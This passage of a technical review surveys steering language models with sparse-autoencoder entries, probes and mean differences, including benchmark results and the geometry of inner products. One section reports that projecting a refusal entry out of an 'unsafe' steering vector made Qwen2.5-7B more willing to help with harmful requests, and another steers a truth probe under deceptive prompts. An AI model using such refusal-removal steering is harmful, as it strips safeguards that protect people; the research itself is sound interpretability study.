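A concept may not have a single dictionary entry. The sparsity penalty can favour several narrow entries over one broad one, which researchers call feature splitting. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, ranked the entries of a Gemma-2-2B SAE by how differently they responded to positive and negative texts. The top entries had the highest cosines with a sentiment probe, but some entries far down the ranking had high cosines too, so selecting only the top entries would miss part of the concept.

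An entry's name can also be a poor guide to what steering with it will do. A language model usually writes the name after reading the texts on which the entry is most active, so the name describes what the encoder vector responds to. Steering adds the decoder vector, and its effect depends on the later layers.

Statistics from ordinary texts can't determine the effect of adding a decoder vector, even if they include the model's outputs. Suppose every activation in a dataset has h₂ = 0. Later layers that compute m = h₁ then give the same output on every text as layers that compute m = h₁ + 5h₂, so all correlations, mean differences and probe weights are the same. Yet adding the decoder vector (0.6, 0.8) raises m by 0.6 in the first case and by 4.6 in the second. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this result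 for any push that leaves the space spanned by the differences between observed activations. In their tests, steering pushes lay almost entirely outside that space. This was nearly inevitable because they compared at most 11 prompts at a time in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Guo and colleagues removed single entries in four combinations of model and SAE. Where the removal changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 91–97% of cases. A linear probe was correct in 17–35% of cases, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. One likely reason is that the probe read only the final token, so it predicted no change for entries that were active only on earlier tokens.

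### A benchmark for reading and steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests dictionary entries, probes, mean differences and trained vectors on the same tasks. It covers two layers in each of two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts are published descriptions of entries in the Gemma Scope SAEs, so each concept has an entry that supposedly matches it.

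The supervised methods train on 144 texts per concept, half of which contain the concept. The test texts include hard negatives, which use a word related to the concept in a different sense. The SAE method detects a concept with an entry's encoder vector and steers with its decoder vector, while the other methods in the table below use one vector for both.

To test steering, Wu and colleagues added each vector while the model answered ten general instructions. Another model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one very low rating makes the whole score low. Wu and colleagues used half of the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other half to measure the result. The table averages the results over the four layers.

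| Vector | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE entry chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Steering vector trained on the output | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Main axis of differences between random pairs of activations | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE entry named after the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
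| Main axis of variation among texts with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The rank correlation between the detection and steering columns is only 0.29. The probe is the second-best detector but the second-worst vector for steering, where it scores slightly below the worst detector. Differences in steering strength are a less likely explanation here than in the 2023 comparisons, because Wu and colleagues tuned the strength separately for each method and concept. Asking the model to include the concept scored 0.894, far higher than any of these vectors.

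ReFT-r1 shows that one vector can both detect a concept and steer toward it fairly well. In training, the vector's dot products with the activations determine how strongly the method adds it, and the loss falls when texts with the concept become more probable, so the vector has to serve both purposes. The other trained steering vector only had to make those texts more probable, yet it came last. The set-up may partly explain this result. Wu and colleagues did not fix this vector's length at 1, as they did for the other learned vectors, and the benchmark's way of setting strengths may have suited it badly.

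The SAE does worse at detection mostly because of how its entry is chosen. The entry named after the concept has an AUROC of 0.695. Choosing the entry with the highest AUROC on the training texts raises this to 0.917, which closes about 90% of the gap to the mean difference. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is partly due to the published names, which tend to describe single words and miss more abstract concepts.

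The dictionary feature that detects the concept better does not steer better. It scores 0.157 on steering, compared with 0.165 for the weaker detector. This makes sense because the researchers chose the feature for how well its encoder vector detects the concept, but steered with its decoder vector.

### Choosing entries by their effect

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that the benchmark used the wrong entries and propose choosing entries by their effect on the output. They apply the logit lens to an entry's decoder vector and list the 20 tokens the vector promotes most. The input score is the share of the entry's top activating tokens that are on this list.

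To get the output score, they add the entry at high strength while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience,". They take the token on the list that now ranks highest among the model's predictions. If it has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of |V| tokens, they compute

(1 − r/|V|) p,

and subtract the same quantity for the model without steering. A score near 1 means that the entry makes one of its own tokens almost certain.

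One study scored 100 random dictionary entries from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Few entries had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were mostly in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third, and both scores were low in between. An entry at layer 8 that responds to "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". An entry at layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

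Even entries with two high scores may be poor choices. One such entry has "contact" at the top of its list, but adding it made the model write "lenses". Apparently, the model continued as if "contact" had just appeared.

Arad and colleagues then repeated the steering half of AxBench on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only concepts whose entries had a high enough output score.

| Entries | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
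|---|---|---|
| All, as originally reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, in the new run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

In the original results, the mean difference scored 0.322 at layer 20 and 0.158 at layer 31, and ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 and 0.401. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain by comparing their filtered entries with the original run. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the gain is 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. At layer 31, three-quarters of the improvement came before any filtering. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may have caused that earlier improvement. If so, the same cause could have raised the mean difference's score too, but they didn't rerun that method.

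The filter also drops a concept whose entry has a low output score instead of finding a better entry for it. The filtered averages therefore cover only concepts whose entries steer, while the averages for the mean difference and ReFT-r1 cover all the concepts. A low output score is still a useful warning for a researcher interested in a particular concept.

Other tests give conflicting results on how much the output score helps. *From Input to Output* (2026) has a language model judge each entry from descriptions of both what activates it and what it does to the output. On 500 concepts at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, average steering quality across different shares of concepts kept was 23% higher with this filter than with no filter, and 31% higher than with the output score. This implies that filtering by output score was about 6% worse than not filtering. *Does higher interpretability imply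 better utility?* (2025) selects entries by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token. This improved average steering in all three models for which the paper reports overall results, most in Gemma-2-2B.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic names with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their posts on the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange. They measured how well each entry's activity predicted each tag, discarded entries with low output scores and kept the 50 best matches. These entries steered Gemma-2-9B almost as well as the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but not as well as prompting. Because the procedure picks the concepts that the dictionary represents best, the result shows that good entries exist but not whether any given concept has one.

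### A label that holds at one strength

Researchers often check an entry's name by steering with it once, at a typical strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) tried a range of strengths, adding entries alone and together. One entry in the small model Qwen3-1.7B was most active on phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", so they named it "AI self-disclaimer". They steered with it while the model answered questions such as "Are you sentient?".

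| Strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

Adding more of the entry made disclaimers rarer, which should not happen if its name described its effect. At +500, the model instead wrote about being "deep in contemplation and introspection". But only 12 of the 96 answers at that strength avoided repeating phrases and kept a normal variety of words, compared with 89 without steering. The usual automatic checks for broken text, which look for loops and very short answers, flagged none of them.

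Subtracting a similar entry in Gemma-2-2B gave cleaner text. At strength 200, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97% to 61%, and the share written in a collective "we" rose from 6% to 100%. About 89% of these answers were intact. The entry's name is less misleading here, since subtracting the entry made disclaimers rarer, as its name would lead one to expect, but the name doesn't cover the change of voice.

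Such switches may be uncommon. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen entries and found no other coherent case. They caution that the screen could have missed some, because the text had usually become incoherent by the strengths at which its style changed. They examined two entries closely. The effect of one increased steadily with strength. The other appeared to reverse at high strength, but only because 89% of the answers had turned into word loops or nonsense.

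Testing entries one at a time can also miss their combined effects. Subtracting the disclaimer entry and two related ones together made the model fill recipes and repair instructions with meaningless placeholder codes in 7 of 72 answers. Subtracting just one of the three, with a push of about the same size, did this in 1 of 90 answers, and random directions did it in 6 of 2,400. Apparently the model can use the remaining entries when one is subtracted, a backup role that no single decoder vector would reveal.

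### Splitting a probe into entries

An SAE can also take apart a direction that came from labelled data. If the SAE rebuilds h well, a probe's score is approximately

w·h ≈ w·b + Σᵢ fᵢ (w·dᵢ),

with the same strengths fᵢ, decoder vectors dᵢ and centre b as in the SAE's formula for the rebuilt activation. The dot product w·dᵢ is how much the score rises when entry i becomes one unit stronger. Tiwari and colleagues ranked entries by the size of this number to find the ones the truth probe relies on. They ranked them separately by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False".

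The next table shows what happened when they subtracted the contributions of different sets of 16 entries from the activation.

| Entries removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score, counting activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Top of the probe's list | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Top of the gradient list | 5.4% | 0.06 |
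| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The entries with the steepest gradients did no better than those at the top of the probe's list, possibly because neither ranking accounts for how active an entry is. Removing entry i changes the output by about −fᵢ(g·dᵢ), where fᵢ is the entry's activation. If the entry is hardly ever active, this change is close to zero however steep the gradient. The first ranking used only the gradient, and the probe's used only w·dᵢ.

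The method in the first row corrects for this by choosing entries that together account for the probe's actual scores. Removing these entries changed the probe's score the most, and it flipped nearly as many answers as projecting out the whole probe direction, which flipped 18.1%. So the probe contained good information about what drives the answers, and much of the apparent mismatch between what the probe reads and what affects behaviour came from ignoring how active the entries were. Tiwari and colleagues draw nearly the same conclusion, attributing the mismatch to the geometric ranking rather than to probes in general.

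Their probe is also unusual because its direction comes from predicting the activations from the statements' labels, which makes it more like a mean difference than like logistic regression weights. They left out a logistic probe because its list of top entries depended on the penalty. Of the 30 entries most aligned with the unpenalised probe, about 23 stayed in the top 30 at C = 1, but only about 4 did at C = 0.01. All of these probes had training accuracies of at least 98%. A list of "the entries a probe uses" may therefore reflect the penalty more than the model.

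The prompts told the model to answer deceptively. When the researchers removed the entries that were high on both lists, 86 of the 90 answers that flipped went from "True" to "False", whether or not "False" was correct, so the flips did not make the model more honest. All these results come from one layer of one model.

### Splitting and cleaning a mean difference

A mean difference splits differently. Averaging the rebuilt activations within each class and subtracting gives

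Δμ = Σᵢ Δfᵢ dᵢ + Δr,

where Δfᵢ is the difference in entry i's average strength between the classes and Δr is the difference in the average rebuilding error. The mean difference is thus a mixture of decoder vectors, and it includes every entry whose average strength differs, for whatever reason. In the earlier two-entry example, with d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), if the concept raises f₁ by 1 and a confound raises f₂ by 0.5, Δμ is again the tilted vector (1.3, 0.4), 17 degrees from d₁.

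In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) looked for such mixtures by training an SAE on differences between activations. One of the mean differences they studied was between unsafe and safe replies to users. They paired each unsafe activation with the most similar safe one in its batch, and trained a dictionary of only 16 entries on the differences within pairs. To name each entry without relying on top examples, they steered with it and had a language model describe the change.

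Some entries stood for hacking or explosives, but others made the model call a request illegal or withhold details. The "unsafe" direction therefore seems to contain a push toward refusing. Perhaps the unsafe replies more often followed harmful requests, so their activations also reflected the harmfulness of the request. The push toward refusing would explain why adding the whole mean difference hardly made the models more willing to help with harmful requests. At layer 13 of Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the score on a test of this willingness only from 0.02 to 0.06. After the researchers projected out a refusal entry, the same method raised the score to 0.35. At the other three layers tested, across two models, the score stayed below 0.09.

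They also measured whether a vector introduced the same concept in answers to different instructions. On average, the selected entries were more consistent than the mean difference in seven of eight settings. Selection accounts for part of this, because discarding entries with unclear effects raises the average.

The parts also depend on the method used to find them. Singular value decomposition, which finds the main axes of the same differences, gave vectors that were about equally consistent but had different meanings. Projecting out the refusal vector from this method at layer 13 raised the compliance score to only 0.11. Hiramatsu and colleagues therefore don't claim that their entries are the true components of the mean difference.

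Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use a dictionary to clean directions instead of replacing them. They pick the k entries that best separate the classes, multiply their strengths by a factor m of 10 to 100, and compute the mean difference or probe from the altered activations. For the mean difference, the result is

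Δμ + (m − 1) Σ Δfᵢ dᵢ,

where the sum covers only the chosen entries. If they chose only d₁ in the example, m = 10 would give (10.3, 0.4), and the angle from d₁ would fall from 17 degrees to 2. If they also chose the confound's entry, the chosen entries would grow together and the direction wouldn't change at all. The method can remove entries that separate the classes poorly, but a confound that separates them well will survive.

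A penalised probe also moves toward the chosen entries, because its weight vector is a weighted sum of the training activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, cleaning raised the average steering success over six concepts from 10 to 19 percentage points for probes and from 19 to 26 for mean differences. A cleaned probe steered about as well as an uncleaned mean difference. Tuning may account for some of the gain, though, because each concept had only 50 test prompts and the researchers tried many combinations of k, m and steering strength.

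### One entry or many

The results with cleaned directions suggest that decoder vectors can steer well in combination. Liu and colleagues tested this more directly by adding many decoder vectors at once, each weighted by how active its entry usually is. The table gives success rates in per cent. For "Similar entries", they filled part of the set with entries whose decoder vectors resemble those of the top-ranked entries.

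| Task and model | No steering | Mean difference | Probe | Many SAE entries | With similar entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge conflicts, Llama-2-7B | 38.1 | 63.6 | 65.4 | 68.5 | 68.6 |
| Sentiment, Llama-2-7B | 38.2 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 59.7 | 62.7 |
| Detoxification, Llama-2-7B | 62.8 | 67.9 | 71.4 | 80.8 | 85.3 |
| Knowledge conflicts, Gemma-2-2B | 41.1 | 60.3 | 42.4 | 58.5 | 59.7 |
| Sentiment, Gemma-2-2B | 38.5 | 42.5 | 44.8 | 46.9 | 47.5 |
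| Detoxification, Gemma-2-2B | 62.5 | 70.8 | 63.5 | 73.8 | 73.8 |

The combined entries beat the mean difference in five of the six cases. However, they may have been applied more strongly, since the comparison doesn't hold the side effect constant, and on sentiment in Llama they lowered a measure of fluency more than the mean difference did. The probe beat the mean difference in four cases, but this result is hard to interpret for the same reason.

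Combining entries is also difficult because adding one decoder vector changes the scores of other entries. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, uses the encoder vectors to predict these changes. The method then picks the combination that should bring the entries' rates of activity closest to their rates in texts of the desired kind. In tests of steering Llama-3.1-8B to ask a particular type of question, the method outperformed cleaned directions for six of seven types.

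These results suggest that SAEs scored low at steering on AxBench largely because the method used one badly chosen entry per concept, and that decoder vectors are not poor steering vectors in general. Measuring how much of the low score came from selection would require testing the mean difference and the selected entries on the same concepts, with the same judge and the same level of side effects. The successful combinations also use labelled examples to choose and weight their entries, which makes them similar to the mean difference. Poor selection cannot explain the probe's low score on AxBench, because the probe was trained on labels for the concept it was supposed to produce.

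## How the choice of inner product changes the comparison

Almost every angle reported so far comes from the ordinary dot product, including the 39 degrees between the probe and the mean difference in the worked example. That angle depends on the coordinates we use for the activations, because a probe and a mean difference are different kinds of object.

The mean difference is a displacement from one activation to another. A probe is a linear functional, a rule that turns an activation into a number. The two are related like the amounts in a shopping basket and the prices on a price list. If a shop starts weighing flour in grams instead of kilograms, the amount of flour becomes 1,000 times larger and its price per unit 1,000 times smaller, so the bill stays the same. The angle between the list of amounts and the list of prices changes even though the purchase is the same. Likewise, the angle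 between a mean difference and a probe depends on the units used for the activations.

### How the two kinds of vector transform

Suppose we re-express every activation as h′ = Ah, where A is an invertible matrix. This loses no information. A displacement v becomes Av, because the difference between Ah and Ak is A(h − k). To keep giving the same scores, a probe has to become A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A with its rows and columns swapped:

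(A⁻ᵀw)·(Ah) = wᵀA⁻¹Ah = w·h.

The table applies both laws to the worked example, where Δμ = (2, 0) and w = (1, −0.8).

| Coordinates | (h₁, h₂) | (h₁ − 0.8h₂, 0.6h₂) | (h₁, h₂ + 5h₁) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 10) |
| Probe | (1, −0.8) | (1, 0) | (5, −0.8) |
| Probe's score for the text at (−0.5, −1.2) | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Dot product of probe and mean difference | 2 | 2 | 2 |
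| Cosine of probe and mean difference | 0.78 | 1 | 0.04 |

The same pair of vectors can look parallel or almost orthogonal depending on the inner product, although the probe's scores don't change. The dot product w·Δμ also stays the same, because it is a difference between two average scores.

Yao and colleagues prove that no nonzero rule can convert probes into displacements consistently across all coordinate systems. For a linear rule, doubling all the activations is enough to show this. Displacements then double and probe weights halve, so the rule would have to turn half the weights into twice the displacement. But a linear rule turns half the weights into half the displacement, so only the zero rule works.

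Rotating the activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, preserves cosines. A cosine between a probe and a displacement is therefore meaningful if there is a reason to rule out other changes of coordinates. There is some reason in the residual stream, because normalisation rescales each activation by its ordinary length, so adjusting the later layers couldn't simply compensate for an arbitrary change of coordinates A. The case is weaker inside an attention head, which compares vectors called queries and keys through their dot products. In the standard design, multiplying every query by one matrix and every key by that matrix's inverse transpose can change the cosine between two keys without changing the model's output. Yao and colleagues conclude that this cosine is not a property of what the model computes.

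Refitting Fisher's discriminant or an unpenalised logistic regression in the new coordinates gives the rewritten probe, A⁻ᵀw, but refitting a penalised logistic regression generally gives a different probe, as the earlier example of standardised inputs showed.

An SAE's encoder vector is a functional and its decoder vector is a displacement, so the cosine between them also depends on the choice of coordinates. Their dot product eᵢ·dᵢ is the same in any coordinates, which is a point in favour of constraining it, as Brzozowski and Chung do.

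Projecting out a vector v mixes the two roles, since computing v·h uses v as a reader and subtracting a multiple of v uses it as a displacement. A version that works in every coordinate system needs two vectors:

h − (w·h / w·v)v.

With the Fisher probe as w and Δμ as v, this sets the probe's score to zero by moving each activation only along Δμ.

### What the activation covariance converts

An inner product provides a way to convert between displacements and probes. Any symmetric positive definite matrix M defines an inner product by ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv. A displacement v converts to the probe Mv, whose score for any vector x is ⟨v, x⟩. A probe w converts to the displacement M⁻¹w.

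The ordinary dot product sets M to the identity matrix, so each direction and its partner have the same entries. Researchers implicitly make this choice when they add a probe's weights to an activation. If M is the inverse within-class covariance, Σ_W⁻¹, the partner of Δμ is Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, which is the Fisher probe. Under this inner product, the probe and the mean difference represent the same object. The middle column of the table shows this because both clouds are round in those coordinates.

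A probe's separation is the gap between its mean scores for the two classes, divided by the standard deviation of its scores within a class. Under the same inner product, the cosine between a probe and the Fisher probe is the probe's separation as a fraction of the best possible separation. In the worked example, the weights (1, 0) give a separation of 2 and the Fisher probe gives 3.33, so the cosine is 0.6. The ordinary cosine between the two is 0.78, which does not measure this fraction.

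Multiplying probe weights by the activation covariance removes the part of the difference in direction that comes from covariance. Mehrafarin and Konstas's probes, for example, pointed well away from the mean differences, but most of that disagreement disappeared after this correction.

Comparing the vectors under Σ_W⁻¹ doesn't remove a confound. If formality shifts the difference in means, Δμ, to (2, 0.5), the Fisher probe, Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, shifts with it, and the two still match perfectly. The match follows from the probe's formula, so it isn't evidence that either vector represents the intended concept.

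Changing the inner product changes how we describe the vectors, but it doesn't change what the model does when we add them. The steering gradient g is a functional that maps an added vector to a change in behaviour. If the later layers respond only to h₂, then g is (0, 1), and adding Δμ = (2, 0) has no effect whichever inner product we use.

The conversion also depends on the texts used to estimate Σ_W. If the covariance in the worked example were −0.8 instead of 0.8, the partner of the same Δμ would point along (1, 0.8).

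A researcher interested in steering might prefer the direction F⁻¹g, which has the smallest side effect for a given gain. Here F measures how sensitive the predictions are to a push. Multiplying by F⁻¹ also turns a functional into a displacement, but it uses the model's response to pushes instead of the spread of its activations.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch base their inner product on the model's output vectors. At the final layer, a language model scores each possible next token y by taking the dot product of the activation h with that token's output vector γ(y):

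P(y | h) ∝ exp(h·γ(y)).

They call h the embedding of the context and γ(y) the unembedding of the token. A concept can have a direction in each space.

To define a concept such as male⇒female, they use pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen". The concept has an unembedding direction u if γ("queen") − γ("king") and the differences for all the other pairs point along u. This direction reads the concept. When we take the log of P("queen")/P("king"), the softmax denominators cancel, leaving

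h·(γ("queen") − γ("king")),

which is a positive multiple of h·u. Unlike a trained probe, u doesn't absorb accidental correlations in a set of texts. If French texts were mostly about men, a probe for gender might learn to use signs of French, but u would not.

The embedding direction v is a displacement between contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Adding v should make "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing the odds of unrelated concepts. Park, Choe and Veitch treat two concepts as unrelated if they are causally separable, meaning they can vary independently. Gender and English⇒French are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because a word can't be in both French and Russian.

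The vectors u and v can differ for the same reason that an SAE's encoder and decoder vectors can. We can reuse the numbers from the two-entry example with the roles reversed. If the unembedding direction is (1, 0) for gender and (0.6, 0.8) for English⇒French, the displacement that raises the gender score by 1 and leaves the French score unchanged is v = (1, −0.75).

The training objective doesn't determine which inner product should connect u and v, because replacing every h with Ah and every γ with A⁻ᵀγ gives exactly the same predictions. Training may still favour one indirectly. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* argues that gradient descent can make independent concepts almost orthogonal under the ordinary dot product, which would explain why ordinary cosines are often useful.

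Park, Choe and Veitch define a causal inner product as one that makes the unembedding directions of causally separable concepts orthogonal. They prove that if there are enough such concepts to span the space, this inner product turns each concept's u into its v. In the example, the matrix

M = [[1, −0.75], [−0.75, 2.125]]

makes (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) orthogonal, and multiplying (1, 0) by M gives (1, −0.75).

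Finding M this way would require the directions of thousands of concepts. They therefore assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing its value on one concept says nothing about its value on a causally separable one. Learning that a random word is French, for instance, tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This narrows the possibilities to a family of inner products with as many free numbers as there are dimensions. Park, Choe and Veitch have no principle for setting those numbers and choose the simplest option:

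M = Cov(γ)⁻¹.

Cov(γ) is the covariance of the output vectors, with every token in the vocabulary counted once. Computing it requires no texts or labels. We can convert a probe into a displacement by multiplying it by either the activation covariance or the inverse of Cov(γ). The second conversion uses an inverse because output vectors, like probes, take inner products with activations. The two conversions agree only if one covariance matches the inverse of the other.

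The corresponding length of a displacement v is √(vᵀCov(γ)v), the standard deviation of the logit changes that v causes across the vocabulary. It closely resembles the capacity that Shafran and Geva measure, except that it weights all tokens equally instead of by their current probabilities.

In the poster *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Geometry of LLMs*, Park, Choe and Veitch estimate u by averaging the differences over a concept's word pairs and rescaling the result to length 1 under the causal inner product. Lee and colleagues report that Park, Choe and Veitch found linear representations in LLaMA-2-7B for concepts including gender, translation and plurality, but not for one part–whole relation.

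Relying on word pairs is a serious restriction. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that the falsehood of "The earth is flat" does not come from any single word. A pair can also be ambiguous, as with "king" and "queen", which differ in gender, first letter and place in a deck of cards. Nguyen and Leng instead use differences between activations, dividing each by its length before summing them. They use either ordinary length or a length defined by Cov(γ).

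### Objections to the causal inner product

Whitening can make vectors nearly orthogonal even if they have nothing to do with concepts. If random vectors vary mostly along 25 directions of a 4,096-dimensional space, the cosine between two of them typically has a magnitude of about 0.2. Whitening spreads the variation evenly over all the dimensions, which reduces that magnitude to 0.016. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a 2025 blog post by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, reports that the expected orthogonality appears "practically everywhere", including where, according to the theory, it should not.

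Finding that inseparable concepts are not orthogonal would also be weak evidence. English⇒French and English⇒Russian both start from English words, so the English vector is subtracted in both. Even if the vectors for the three languages were random, orthogonal and equal in length, the two difference vectors would have a cosine of 0.5.

Follow-up work by Park and colleagues extended the theory to hierarchies, predicting that the step from "animal" to "mammal" is orthogonal to the vector for "animal". *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) tested this on mathematical concepts in two models, using the follow-up's method of whitening the activations. The cosine between a parent's vector and the step to its child was −0.67 to −0.68, compared with −0.70 when an unrelated concept replaced the parent. The predicted value was 0, whereas the cosine would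 be −0.71 if the parent's and child's vectors were orthogonal to each other and equal in length. The vectors for a concept and its parent were therefore almost as unrelated as those for two random concepts. This counts against the extension to hierarchies, at least for these concepts, but it doesn't test the original theorem or the output covariance.

Under the theorem, an inner product that makes separable concepts orthogonal also converts readers into displacements. This holds whether or not the orthogonality is surprising. Adding Cov(γ)⁻¹u and checking which outputs change is a more useful test than counting how many concept pairs are orthogonal. Yao and colleagues make a related argument for stating the inner product openly, because doing so turns the dispute into the question of which inner product justifies the claim of orthogonality.

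Lee and colleagues also object that the proofs apply only to the final layer, where the activation is multiplied directly by the output vectors. At earlier layers, Cov(γ) no longer describes the effect of an added vector, because later layers change their own outputs in response to the vector as well as carrying it forward. F extends the idea to earlier layers by measuring sensitivity through the layers that follow. But F changes with context, so there is no longer a guarantee that one fixed matrix converts every concept.

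Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, tested whether the causal inner product helps transfer concept vectors between languages. They whitened the vectors with the output covariance, rotated them to match the other language, and undid the whitening. They then repeated this with randomized covariances, which had the same variances but along random axes. Across 17 models and four language pairs, the real covariance beat a plain rotation 50.3% of the time, and the randomized ones beat it 51.0% of the time (p = 0.95 for the difference). The real axes, which should carry the causal structure, therefore made no detectable difference. This doesn't refute the theorem, because transferring vectors between languages is a different task from turning a probe into a steering vector.

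Acharya and colleagues found that concept vectors from activations tend to have small components along the axes where output vectors vary most. They sorted the axes of the output covariance from most to least variance and added up the squared length of each concept's mean difference along them. On average, the axes needed to reach half of the squared length held 93% of the variance, compared with 76% for random vectors. By a related measure, mean differences leaned toward the low-variance axes in all 17 models, but they leaned further than random vectors in only 13.

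In the four models tested, differences between output vectors, such as γ("queen") − γ("king"), leaned the opposite way, toward high-variance axes. We would expect this contrast under the causal inner product, because converting a reader into a displacement divides each component by its variance. For example, if the variances are 4 and 0.25, a reader of (1, 1) becomes a displacement of (0.25, 4). But the theorem doesn't explain why trained probes in Llama and Qwen models also leaned toward the low-variance axes, since a probe is the same kind of object as a difference between output vectors.

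Steering along low-variance axes caused less interference than steering along high-variance ones in four of five models. Part of this advantage is automatic at the final layer, because a steering vector of a given length changes the logits less when it points along a low-variance axis.

### Steering in the dual coordinates

A vector can have side effects even when it preserves the logit differences it should, because probabilities depend on all the logits together. Raising the logit of "queen" relative to "king", for example, can also take probability from an unrelated word. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of the causal inner product and proposes a method that works with probabilities directly.

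They start from the "type mismatch" in adding a probe w to an activation h. To resolve it, they describe each final-layer activation by a second set of coordinates, the average output vector under the model's current prediction:

φ(h) = Σ P(y | h) γ(y).

Like the output vectors, w is applied to an activation through a dot product, so it can be added to φ(h) without mixing two types of vector. Dual steering therefore solves for a new activation whose dual coordinates are φ(h) + tw, where t sets the steering strength.

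The ordinary and dual coordinates describe the same predictions, but a straight line in one is generally not straight in the other. Park, Nief and colleagues show this with a model that matches captions to images. At the midpoint between "a black dog" and "a white dog" in the ordinary coordinates, the top-ranked image showed a black-and-white dog, which fits both captions. At the midpoint in the dual coordinates, the prediction was an equal mixture of the predictions for the two captions.

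A toy vocabulary of three words illustrates the effect on steering. The output vectors are (0, 0) for "father", (1, 0) for "mother" and (1, 1) for "friend", and steering starts from h = (0, 0), where all three words are equally likely. The log-odds of "mother" against "father" equal h₁, the first coordinate of h, so the exact probe for this concept is w = (1, 0). The table compares three ways of raising those log-odds to 2.

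| New activation | Father | Mother | Friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), before steering | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| (2, 0), adding the probe | 6% | 47% | 47% |
| (2, −1), using the vocabulary covariance | 9% | 67% | 24% |
| (2, −0.57), dual steering | 8% | 59% | 33% |

Adding the probe raises "friend" as much as "mother", because both output vectors have a first coordinate of 1. The fixed direction Cov(γ)⁻¹w overcorrects. Dual steering moves probability from "father" to "mother" and leaves "friend" unchanged.

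The main theorem explains why. Suppose that the probe is exact, meaning that the concept's log-odds equal w·h plus a constant at every activation. Among all activations with a given probe score, consider the one whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the original ones. As h changes, the gradient of this divergence is φ(h) − φ(h₀), where h₀ is the original activation. At a minimum with w·h held fixed, that gradient must be a multiple of w, which gives

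φ(h) = φ(h₀) + tw.

So if there is a minimum, dual steering finds it.

This minimises the total change in the prediction. To show that it also minimises the unwanted part of that change, Park, Nief and colleagues also assume that outputs either form pairs, such as "father" and "mother", or are neutral, such as "friend", and that the concept splits every pair in the same proportion. The divergence is then the sum of a term for the concept and a term for everything else. All activations with the same probe score have the same concept term, so minimising the total also minimises the other term.

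For a small step, the change in φ is approximately Cov[γ | h] times the change in h, where Cov[γ | h] is the covariance of the output vectors weighted by the model's current probabilities. The required step is therefore

Δh = ε Cov[γ | h]⁻¹w,

where ε is small. At the final layer, Cov[γ | h] is the sensitivity matrix F, so this is the formula F⁻¹g with a probe in place of the gradient. It is also the causal inner product's conversion with one change: tokens count in proportion to their current probability instead of equally.

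In the toy example, the starting prediction gives every word the same weight, so steering with the causal inner product and dual steering both begin along (1, −0.5). Steering with the causal inner product keeps that direction, while dual steering recomputes the covariance as the prediction changes, so its path bends toward (2, −0.57).

When a model's prediction is confident, only a few words have much probability, and the covariance may contain no variation along the probe. If only "father" and "uncle" are likely, for example, female words have almost no probability to increase. Park, Nief and colleagues therefore add a small multiple of the identity matrix before inverting, as Wang and colleagues do with F. This brings back some dependence on the ordinary dot product.

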